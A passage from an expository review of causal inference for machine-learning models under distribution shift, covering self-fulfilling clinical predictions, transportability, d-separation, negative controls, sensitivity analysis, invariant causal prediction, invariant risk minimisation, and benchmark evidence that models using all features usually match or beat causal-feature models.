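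The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, fewer of them will have heart attacks and the model will look less accurate. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration gives a better warning than the AUC. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but observed survival fell to 20%. But the usual response to lost calibration is to update the model on recent data. The updated model would predict 20% survival, and this would remain accurate for as long as the centre withheld treatment because of the prediction, so the model would be calibrated but still harmful.

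van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated on the old data can stay calibrated in use only if, in every group, either the treatment has not changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. That goes slightly too far. A model that spared patients a burdensome treatment with no effect on their survival would meet the condition, and sparing patients side effects was the cancer centre's aim in the first place.

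They recommend judging a model by what happens to patients. The best method is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compares the outcomes of all the patients in both groups. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is weaker, because other things may change at the same time.

### Using an old trial to judge a new model

Developers update models much more often than hospitals can run trials. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose using data from an old trial to calculate upper and lower bounds on how patients would do with a new, untried model.

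Developers can run the new model on the old trial's patients to see what it would have predicted, and they now know the true diagnoses. They don't know how doctors would have responded to those predictions or how the patients would have done. Zhang and colleagues make assumptions about this, including that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that doctors trust a model more when it performs better on a given type of patient, and that this trust improves outcomes when the model's prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

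In one of their examples, a patient has pneumonia, and the new model would have predicted it correctly. One old model also predicted pneumonia and had a slightly better record on such patients. Another old model wrongly predicted bronchitis. On average, outcomes with the new model should be at least as good as with the old model that predicted bronchitis, because the new model's prediction is correct. They should be no better than with the old model that predicted pneumonia, because doctors would trust the new model a little less. If 80% of such patients recovered with the model that predicted bronchitis and 90% with the old model that predicted pneumonia, the new model's recovery rate would be between 80% and 90%.

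The assumptions could fail, for example if doctors tend to do the opposite of what a model suggests. An old trial can sometimes reveal this. If patients did worse with the model that was right about them than with the one that was wrong, the first assumption is false. But passing this check doesn't prove the assumption will hold for the next model. In a test on partly simulated data, the bounds could be tighter than those from earlier work.

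The method also assumes that a prediction can't change the true answer. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since predicting pneumonia doesn't affect whether the patient already has it. The assumption fails for the cancer centre's model, because its predictions influence treatment, which affects six-month survival. So the new method helps with frequent updates but does not solve the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

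### Is probability enough?

Pearl argues from the three levels that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, however large the data and however sophisticated the method. He also wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as the effect of banning cigarettes. This second claim is about the machines of the time, and it does not follow from the first, because a system may have learned from experiments or from text in which people describe them.

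Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that ordinary probability can answer causal questions without special tools, provided the modeller writes down a joint distribution over everything of interest, including the world as it would be after the intervention. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who is baffled that Pearl complicates statistical problems with causal structure.

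They use aspirin as an example. People with worse headaches take more of it, and their headaches also last longer. If Z is the initial severity, T the dose and Y the duration, their model is

$$T = Z^a\, \varepsilon_T, \qquad Y = \frac{Z^b}{T^c}\, \varepsilon_Y$$

where the ε terms are random noise and c measures how well aspirin works. With the values they use for one of their graphs (a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1), people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about 55% longer on average. A model that simply predicted duration from dose would make aspirin look harmful.

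To find the effect of assigning a dose, they add a second set of variables, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for a world in which someone else sets the dose. They then state how the two worlds are related. Severity has the same distribution in both, and a given severity and dose lead to the same distribution of durations in both, but in the second world the dose no longer depends on severity. Ordinary probability theory then gives the expected duration for an assigned dose t\*, which is proportional to

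$$(t^*)^{-c}$$

With c = 1, doubling the dose halves the expected duration. The calculation doesn't use the do-operator anywhere.

This is correct, and it does not conflict with the hierarchy theorem. The data come only from the first world, so it has to be assumed that severity and dose lead to the same durations in both worlds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that simply conditioning on the dose gives the wrong answer and that causal questions require substantial modelling assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the field as needing assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. So Pearl and his critics agree that observed correlations alone do not determine the effects of actions, which is the point that matters most for a theory-free model.

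Much of the dispute is about the word "statistical". Pearl uses it for relationships among the observed variables. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it for anything that probability theory can express, and think the narrow use is confusing and historically inaccurate. In the pneumonia example, their method would give the same adjustment formula. The hospital would have to assume that patients with the same asthma status and care would still die at the same rate if doctors no longer chose the care. This is the earlier assumption about unmeasured severity, and a doctor could object to it on the same grounds.

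Researchers also disagree about which tools make mistakes less likely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard Pearl's notation as a useful shorthand, but they point out that it can mislead. In an ordinary probabilistic graph, an arrow from asthma to care (A → C) and an arrow from care to asthma (C → A) can describe the same data, so a modeller may choose either. The choice matters once the modeller uses the do-operator, because a model with C → A could imply that moving patients to the ward changes how many of them have asthma. A modeller who writes out both worlds doesn't rely on the arrow for this, but has to state explicitly that asthma would be equally common in each.

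## How a causal model shows which predictions will fail

An arrow from asthma to care implies that doctors can change how they choose care without changing how many patients have asthma. Such implications help show whether a prediction will fail, because they indicate which learned probabilities should still hold after a particular change.

### Which way the cause runs

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that how a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. If more people catch flu, for example, the proportion of flu cases that lead to a fever stays the same.

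Under this assumption, the type of shift depends on whether a model's inputs are causes or effects of the outcome. With causal features, a change in how common the inputs are leaves P(y given x) as it was, which is covariate shift. With anti-causal features, such as symptoms, a change in how common the outcome is leaves P(x given y) as it was, which is label shift. The model's predictions then go wrong, because they depend on the old frequency of the outcome through Bayes' rule:

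$$P(y \text{ given } x) = \frac{P(x \text{ given } y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

Many ordinary tasks are anti-causal. Someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a digit recogniser works backwards from the image to the intended digit. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) applies the same reasoning to diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. For the clinic whose patients had more fevers this winter, this reasoning would favour the estimate of 88% accuracy over the 77% that covariate shift implies.

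The modeller needs to know both the direction of cause and where the change enters. Flu causes fever in all three explanations of the clinic's records, but the nurse who sends people home produces covariate shift because she selects them by temperature. The two types of shift can also coincide. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that when the input fully determines the outcome, covariate shift holds even if the outcome causes the input. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that predictions can fail even if P(y given x) is unchanged, because a model fitted to limited data may be accurate only where the training inputs were common.

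### Carrying a result to a new population

Suppose a trial in one city finds that a treatment raises a health score by 10 points in young people and by 2 points in old people. In that city, 70% of people are young, so the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. In a second city, only 20% are young. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the average effect there will be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points.

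Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when such a calculation is valid. They call an effect transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population from experiments elsewhere and observations in the new population. The simplest formula is the one just used:

$$P^*(y \text{ given } do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \text{ given } do(x), z)\; P^*(z)$$

The star marks the new population, and z is the age group. A node S in the causal graph shows the assumptions, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Here S points to age but not to the health score. The missing arrow represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both populations. A doctor who knew that the second city had many more smokers could object to that assumption.

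The formula can fail if z only stands in for age. Suppose the trial recorded a vocabulary test instead, and that in the first city every old person passed and no young person did. The measured effect would be 2 points for those who passed and 10 for those who failed. In the second city, 80% of people pass. If this is because 80% are old, the average effect is 3.6 points, as before. But the second city might have the same mix of ages as the first and better schools, so that many young people pass too. The average effect would then be 7.6 points, as in the first city, and reweighting by test result would wrongly give 3.6. The test results alone can't show which explanation is true.

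Pearl and Bareinboim cite their earlier proof that a fixed set of rules can derive a valid formula from the diagram whenever one exists. If S points to every variable, the trial provides no usable information about the second city.

### Reading a graph

The node S is also useful for ordinary predictions. The relationship that a model uses to predict y from x will hold in the new population if x blocks every path between S and y. D-separation is the rule for deciding whether x blocks these paths, and it builds on three small graphs.

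- In a chain, A → B → C, A and C usually correlate, but they are independent among cases with the same value of B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same is true. B is a common cause, and comparing only cases with the same B removes the correlation it produces.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the pattern is reversed. A and C are independent, but they usually correlate among cases with the same value of B.

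Two coin tosses illustrate the collider. The result of one gives no information about the other, but among pairs with at least one tail, if the first coin is heads, the second must be tails.

A set of variables blocks a longer path if it includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. It also blocks the path if the path contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects is in the set. When the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in any data the graph can generate.

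In the clinic's case, the model predicts flu from fever, so the question is whether fever blocks the path between S and flu.

| What changed | Graph | Does fever block the path? | Chance of flu given fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flu | S → flu → fever | No, S points directly to flu | May change |
| Nurse sends people home | flu → fever → recorded ← S | Yes, fever is the middle of a chain | Stays the same |
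| Another virus | S → virus → fever ← flu | No, fever is a collider and opens the path | May change |

An epidemiologist can fill in this table before any laboratory results arrive, although the records alone can't show which row applies.

### Patterns that would contradict the graph

D-separation also lets people test a graph against data. Suppose a doctor believes that infection causes sweating only by causing fever, so the graph is infection → fever → sweating. Among patients with the same temperature, sweating should then be equally common with and without an infection. If 60% of infected patients with a temperature of 39 °C sweat, compared with 40% of uninfected ones, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the graph is wrong. The doctor could then look for another route from infection to sweating, or for a common cause.

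Some of these tests use only inputs, so staff can run them on new patients without waiting for diagnoses. For example, the graph may imply that two symptoms are independent given a third. A failed test would point to a particular part of the graph, whereas an out-of-distribution score gives only a general warning. All of these tests come from the arrows that the modeller leaves out of the graph.

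### Negative controls

Researchers can also test for an association that should not exist. Suppose vaccinated people die of flu less often than unvaccinated people. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. Researchers could compare how often people in the two groups break a leg. The vaccine can't prevent broken legs, so a large difference would suggest that the groups differed in other ways.

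Broken legs are a negative control outcome here. A valid one must be unaffected by the treatment and share its sources of bias with the outcome of interest (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). Researchers can also use a negative control exposure, which can't affect the outcome but shares the bias of the real treatment. According to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, political scientists and economists use a closely related check called a placebo test.

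The same idea can reveal a shortcut. If a network can learn to predict COVID-19 from X-rays with the lungs covered, the images must contain other signs of the diagnosis.

Negative controls can raise false alarms or miss real problems. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that measurement error or missing data can produce an association when there is no confounding. Two biases can also cancel out in the control, and a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the result of interest. If vaccinated people break their legs 10% less often, it does not follow that health differences explain 10 percentage points of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

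Researchers can't test whether the bias is shared, so they need to argue that it is. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the bias would be the same. Schuemie and colleagues instead use dozens of controls to estimate how large the errors in a kind of study tend to be, then widen the reported uncertainty to match. This still assumes that the controls as a group reflect the biases in the result of interest.

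### Tracing a drop in performance

When outcomes are known and a model is doing worse than before, a causal graph can help explain why. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop in performance among the mechanisms in the graph. They calculate what the error would be if only some mechanisms had changed by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones in those respects.

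The contribution of one change can depend on what else has changed. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% in the old conditions. It would be 14% if only the patients' ages changed, 12% if only the effect of age on illness changed, and 20% with both changes. The age mix adds 4 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second. Zhang and colleagues take the average over all possible orders, known as the Shapley value:

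$$\text{age mix: } \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 8) = 6 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{effect of age: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 6) = 4 \text{ points}$$

They tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. To create a known shift, they removed many older patients from the Midwestern training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the age distribution. Adding older patients to the training data shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%, a better result than retraining on the few Southern patients available or on both regions together.

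The method needs labelled cases from both settings, so it explains a failure after it has happened. It also needs the correct causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two graphs, X → Y and Y → X, produce the same increase in error, but the increase comes from the mechanism that generates X in one and Y in the other. For tumour images, they assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at images. That is reasonable if the label means the pathologist's opinion, but if it means the tumour itself, the arrow should run from the label to the image.

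*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from 53 patients. When a different expert had drawn the reference outlines, the method attributed an average performance loss of 7.4% to the change in drawing style and 1.6% to the images. When the scans came from a new centre, it attributed 2.6% to drawing style and 6.5% to the images. This is the expected pattern, but individual results varied by more than these averages, and the true contributions were unknown.

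Some methods need less causal knowledge. *ShapShift* (2026) describes one by Feng and colleagues that only requires users to divide the features into two groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a way to find subgroups for which a model's performance drops a lot, and to test whether a change in particular inputs, or in how outcomes depend on them, can explain the drop.

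### Testing a model before outcomes arrive

Software can also change the data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes including the data pipeline in the causal graph, so that users can tell a parsing error from a real change in the world. In October 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by a team from Amsterdam and Milan, used this distinction to estimate a model's performance without new outcomes.

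Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening records and entered zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before. The team compared two existing ways to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of departures it caught. Importance weighting assumes the population changed, while optimal transport assumes only the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

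| What really changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true and did worse than making no adjustment when it was false.

The team's own method has four steps.

1. Use the software's logs to find out what has changed in the recording, such as the share of users whose records could not be matched.
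2. Introduce the same fault into old data with known outcomes.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on these altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

To estimate what a repair would achieve, the team repeats the test with that fault removed.

They tested this on twelve standard datasets and on records of subscriptions, trips and loans, adding six kinds of simulated fault. With missing data on the twelve datasets, the estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 1.70 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting and 3.38 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best, though assuming no change was better for the F1 score on loans with missing data. Reweighting also improved estimates of the benefit of repairs in every comparison the team reported.

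In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, a failure to match user profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a fault in the payment data would have helped most. In week 9, the method correctly identified a currency fault as the most valuable one to repair, while the same test without reweighting suggested that fixing it would do slight harm. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults had not caused that fall, and the team did not establish what had.

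The experiments mostly assume that engineers have identified every fault correctly. In a partial test, estimates improved as the team identified more of four simultaneous faults, but the test did not cover misidentified faults. The reweighting also assumes that people who look alike on the unaffected features still behave as they did before. This could be false if a competitor has cut its prices, and the software logs that a company can check for a failed match may not show the price cut.

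### When the data fit more than one graph

The vocabulary test shows that an unmeasured variable can leave no trace in the data. But even when all the relevant variables are measured, different graphs can imply the same independences. Suppose exercise lowers weight and lower weight reduces blood pressure, so the graph is exercise → weight → blood pressure. Alternatively, higher weight may make people exercise less and also raise their blood pressure, which gives exercise ← weight → blood pressure. In both graphs, exercise and blood pressure are independent among people of the same weight, so no independence test can distinguish the graphs.

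But the two graphs differ on which predictions will fail. Suppose half of a town exercises, and 20% of those people have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the others. A campaign then gets everyone to exercise. If the first graph is right, 20% of the town will eventually have high blood pressure. If the second is right, the figure will stay at 30%, and a model that predicts blood pressure from exercise will wrongly predict 20%. A modeller who chose the wrong graph could estimate the figure very precisely from a large survey and still be off by 10 percentage points.

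Knowing which mechanism changed may not settle how it changed either. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half of its tails into heads, or turning all of its tails into heads and half of its heads into tails. They propose that a robot in a new environment should track several such possibilities and revise their probabilities as it acts. Their results are mathematical, and they report no experiments.

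### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers usually respond to doubts about hidden confounders with a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In a famous early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait led people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain all of this difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait.

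The same reasoning applies to the hospital's estimate that 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on the ward. Only 10% of them had gone there, so the estimate assumes that the other 90% would have died at the same rate. Suppose their rate would really have been 30% + δ. The death rate with everyone on the ward would then be

$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times (30\% + \delta) = 30\% + 0.9\,\delta$$

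If δ is 10 points, the rate is 39%. If the 12% estimate for patients without asthma is right, the two groups would do equally well only if δ were −20 points. The patients whom doctors sent to intensive care would then have had a 10% risk on the ward, much lower than the risk for the patients who stayed there. A doctor at the hospital could judge whether that was likely.

Corrections based on negative controls need similar checks. Penning de Vries and Groenwold describe one in which researchers fit a straight-line model of the control outcome using the treatment and the main outcome. If the two coefficients are b_T and b_Y, the estimated effect of the treatment is

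$$\theta = \frac{\rho - b_T}{b_Y}$$

where ρ measures a link between treatment and control that the basic method assumes to be zero. (The paper prints the numerator with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own formula for ρ = 0.) With b_T = −0.6 and b_Y = 0.2, the effect is 3 if ρ is 0, but it disappears if ρ is −0.6. Penning de Vries and Groenwold treat ρ as a number to vary, because the method can't estimate it from the same data.

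A sensitivity analysis can therefore show that a conclusion would hold under any plausible hidden cause, or that a weak one would overturn it, but not whether such a cause exists. It also covers only the errors that someone has thought to include. For example, varying the strength of a confounder in the town's survey would not reveal that the arrow between exercise and weight pointed the wrong way. Persuading a randomly chosen half of the inactive people to exercise, and measuring everyone's blood pressure later, could distinguish between the two graphs.

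## Whether models built on causes predict better in new settings

If a causal graph shows which relationships will hold after a change, a developer could build a model that uses only those. Many researchers expect such a model to work better in a new hospital or region than one that uses every available feature. A proof supports this expectation under demanding conditions, but on real data, models that use every feature have usually done at least as well.

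### The invariance principle

According to the invariance principle, the chance of each outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when interventions change other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, call the set of direct causes S\* and require, for any two settings e and f, that

$$P^e(Y \text{ given } X_{S^*}) = P^f(Y \text{ given } X_{S^*})$$

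The settings may differ in any way except in how the causes produce Y.

The word "all" matters because a model that uses only some of the causes can fail as badly as one that uses a shortcut. In the pneumonia example, asthma is a cause of death, but the death rate given asthma alone changes when the hospital changes its admission rule. The death rate stays the same given both asthma and the kind of care.

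A second example, adapted from one by Arjovsky and colleagues, shows what is at stake in choosing features. Suppose a doctor wants to predict liver damage Y in factory workers. Exposure to a solvent, E, causes the damage, and damaged livers release an enzyme, M, into the blood. Exposure is a causal feature and the enzyme is an anti-causal one. Measured as differences from the average,

$$Y = E + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad M = Y + \varepsilon_M$$

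where E and ε_Y each have a variance of 10 and ε_M, the error in the blood test, has a variance of 1. A model that uses only exposure predicts Y = E, with a mean squared error of 10. The best model with both features predicts (E + 10M)/11, with an error of only 0.91.

Suppose the laboratory's machine breaks and reports the average enzyme level for everyone. The exposure model still has an error of 10, but the two-feature model's error rises to 18. If the machine instead reports a value 10 units above average for everyone, the two-feature model's error is 101, and larger faults would raise it without limit.

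### The worst-case guarantee

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general guarantee before testing how useful it is. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions that interventions on the features could produce, and let θ be the numbers that define a model. The model that uses the true causal relationship has the smallest possible worst-case loss:

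$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\right]$$

The guarantee mainly requires that the features include every direct cause of the outcome and that the new setting differ from the old one only through interventions on the features, so that the causes still produce the outcome in the same way.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the worst case. Suppose the laboratory's new machine works but is less precise, with an error variance of v instead of 1. The error of the two-feature model is then

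$$\frac{10 + 100v}{121}$$

This error doesn't reach 10, the error of the exposure model, until v is 12. A doctor who ignores the enzyme accepts an error 11 times as large today to guard against a very bad machine. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

### Finding stable relationships by comparing settings

The doctor may not know which features are causes. Peters and colleagues turned the invariance principle into a method for finding them, called invariant causal prediction, which needs data from at least two settings. Its users don't need to know which interventions made the settings differ, as long as no intervention acted on the outcome itself. The basic version assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders of the outcome.

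1. List every possible subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the outcome has the same relationship to those features in every setting, with the same spread of errors.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose the doctor has data from two factories, and exposure has a variance of 10 in factory A and 20 in factory B. Everything else is the same.

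| Features used | Best prediction and error, factory A | Best prediction and error, factory B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 20 | 0, error 30 | No |
| Exposure | E, error 10 | E, error 10 | Yes |
| Enzyme | 0.952M, error 0.952 | 0.968M, error 0.968 | No |
| Both | (E + 10M)/11, error 0.91 | (E + 10M)/11, error 0.91 | Yes |

Exposure is the only feature in both passing subsets, so the method correctly returns exposure. (The doctor would need a lot of data to detect the small difference in the enzyme row.) If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the method returns only true causes at least 95% of the time, because whenever the true set passes, a feature outside it can't be in every passing subset. With data from only one setting, even the empty subset passes, and the method returns nothing.

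The last row of the table shows that the method can be a poor choice for prediction. Exposure and enzyme together are just as stable across these factories as exposure alone, and their error is 11 times smaller. The method drops the enzyme because its purpose is to find causes. At a third factory that used the same blood test, dropping the enzyme would make predictions less accurate.

### Invariant risk minimisation

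Testing every subset is impractical with many features, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. It also makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel is a cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find stable relationships in such data. A network Φ turns each input into a representation, and a classifier w turns the representation into a prediction. Training looks for a representation for which one classifier is the best possible in every setting:

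$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi), \quad \text{where } R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \text{ for every setting } e \text{ and every classifier } v$$

Here R^e is the expected loss in setting e, and the condition means that no other classifier v does better than w in any setting. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, and 90% in another. A classifier that uses ground colour should rely on it more in the second country, so no single classifier can be best in both. The representation must therefore leave out ground colour.

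This problem is very hard to solve directly, because checking any representation means finding the best classifier for it in each setting. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative measures how much the loss in a setting would change if someone scaled all the network's outputs slightly up or down. Training penalizes the network if scaling would lower the loss in any setting, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

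Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the images had the wrong label, so a classifier that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. A network with ordinary training was right 87.4% of the time on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. With IRM, the figures were 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test set, so IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour.

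### Problems in theory and in a fair comparison

Other researchers soon found that this success depended on the example. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied data in which some hidden features have the same relationship with the label in every setting, while others, the environmental features, have a relationship with it that varies. Even with unlimited data from each setting, if the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the model is also linear, IRM finds the ideal classifier only when there are more training settings than environmental features. With too few settings, the IRM solution relies on environmental features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one. Colored MNIST has two training settings and only one obvious environmental feature, colour.

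For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a classifier can nearly satisfy the practical objective and behave almost ideally in the training settings, yet make nearly the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model in settings that differ enough from them. If the environmental correlations are reversed in these new settings, the classifier is almost always wrong. The proof does not show that training would find such a classifier.

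The penalty in the practical version is also weaker than the full requirement. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* simplifies Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every setting, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training settings and 10% of the time in the test. The table gives the average loss, where loss is half the squared error.

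| | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training setting | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training setting | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test setting | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

All three classifiers choose the label that matches the shape, so they make the same number of errors and differ only in their confidence. When shape and colour disagree, full IRM gives that label a probability of 90%, ordinary training 72% and practical IRM 65%. In the test setting, that label is right in 99% of these cases. A user who relied on confidence to detect errors would therefore be worse off with practical IRM than with ordinary training.

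*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) provides the main practical evidence from this period. It compares ordinary training with eight methods designed for new settings, including IRM, on seven image collections. The benchmark uses the same network designs and tuning effort for each method, and covers 45,900 trained networks. The table gives accuracy in percent on settings left out of training.

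| | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average over seven collections | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Camera-trap pictures from new locations | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Colored MNIST, tuned on the test setting | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three tests, each leaving out a different setting, so they are not comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues.

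The last two rows help explain these results. Developers usually choose λ and other tuning values by checking which work best on held-out images from the training settings. A network that uses colour does best on those images, so choosing this way undoes the benefit of IRM. IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose these values using labelled images from the test setting, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that any method for new settings is incomplete until its designers say how to tune it.

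### Sixteen prediction tasks

IRM might have failed because it is a poor way to find causes in images. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by using tables, in which each feature has a meaning, and choosing the causal features themselves. They covered 16 tasks, such as predicting unemployment, voting and hospital readmission, across health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was naturally divided into settings, so they could train models in some and test them in others.

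They sorted each task's features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider "arguably causal" group also included features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it. Anti-causal features were those the outcome almost certainly affects, with little case for the reverse.

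One task was to predict whether a person had a diagnosis of diabetes, with the settings defined by race. There were 25 features.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal (includes the causal ones) | 17 | Obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

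Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, so obesity is only arguably causal. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including decision-tree ensembles, neural networks for tabular data and methods designed to withstand shifts. On the eight tasks with enough training settings, they also tested IRM and four other methods based on causal ideas. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and chose among them using data from the training settings.

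In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both inside and outside the training settings. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with the smaller causal group in every task. Causal features also didn't make accuracy more stable across settings. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less outside the training settings with all features than with causal features. The drop was clearly smaller with causal features only in predicting hospital deaths, where it was small because the model predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

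The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks that had them. Models that used only anti-causal features were no better than a constant guess in the training settings and sometimes did extremely badly in new ones. Such features can still help because a symptom can be informative when combined with other features, as the enzyme was with exposure.

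IRM and the other causal methods never outperformed a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

The causal groups may have lost because they contained too little information. They were small, with only five of 7,491 features in the hospital-death task, and in seven tasks the models that used them did little more than predict the more common outcome. But the arguably causal group in the hospital-death task had 1,445 features, and it didn't beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tried removing single features from the causal group, adding single features to the arguably causal group, and drawing 500 random groups of features for each task. The full set lost to some of these groups in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Nastl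 and Hardt could not explain why all the winning groups left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the result.

They state that their findings "don't contradict the theory", because its conditions probably don't hold in these datasets. They conclude that people who recommend causal methods now need to provide real datasets on which the methods work. They also suggest that social scientists would be less surprised by the findings than machine-learning researchers, since causal effects often differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

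### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, using plots from Nastl and Hardt's own appendix that show how much concept shift each feature had between the training and test settings. They looked at the income, public health coverage and voting tasks, where causal features had lost by the widest margins.

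Many of the features labelled causal had the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many non-causal features had little or no concept shift, so a model could rely on them safely. It is therefore unsurprising that the models with all features did better. Machlanski and colleagues argue that either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders, so the theory's conditions did not hold in these experiments.

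The shifts may have other explanations. The plots show one feature at a time, while the invariance principle applies to all the causes together. If people in one state are better educated, people born in a given place may have different incomes in that state than elsewhere, even if education and birthplace affect income in the same way everywhere.

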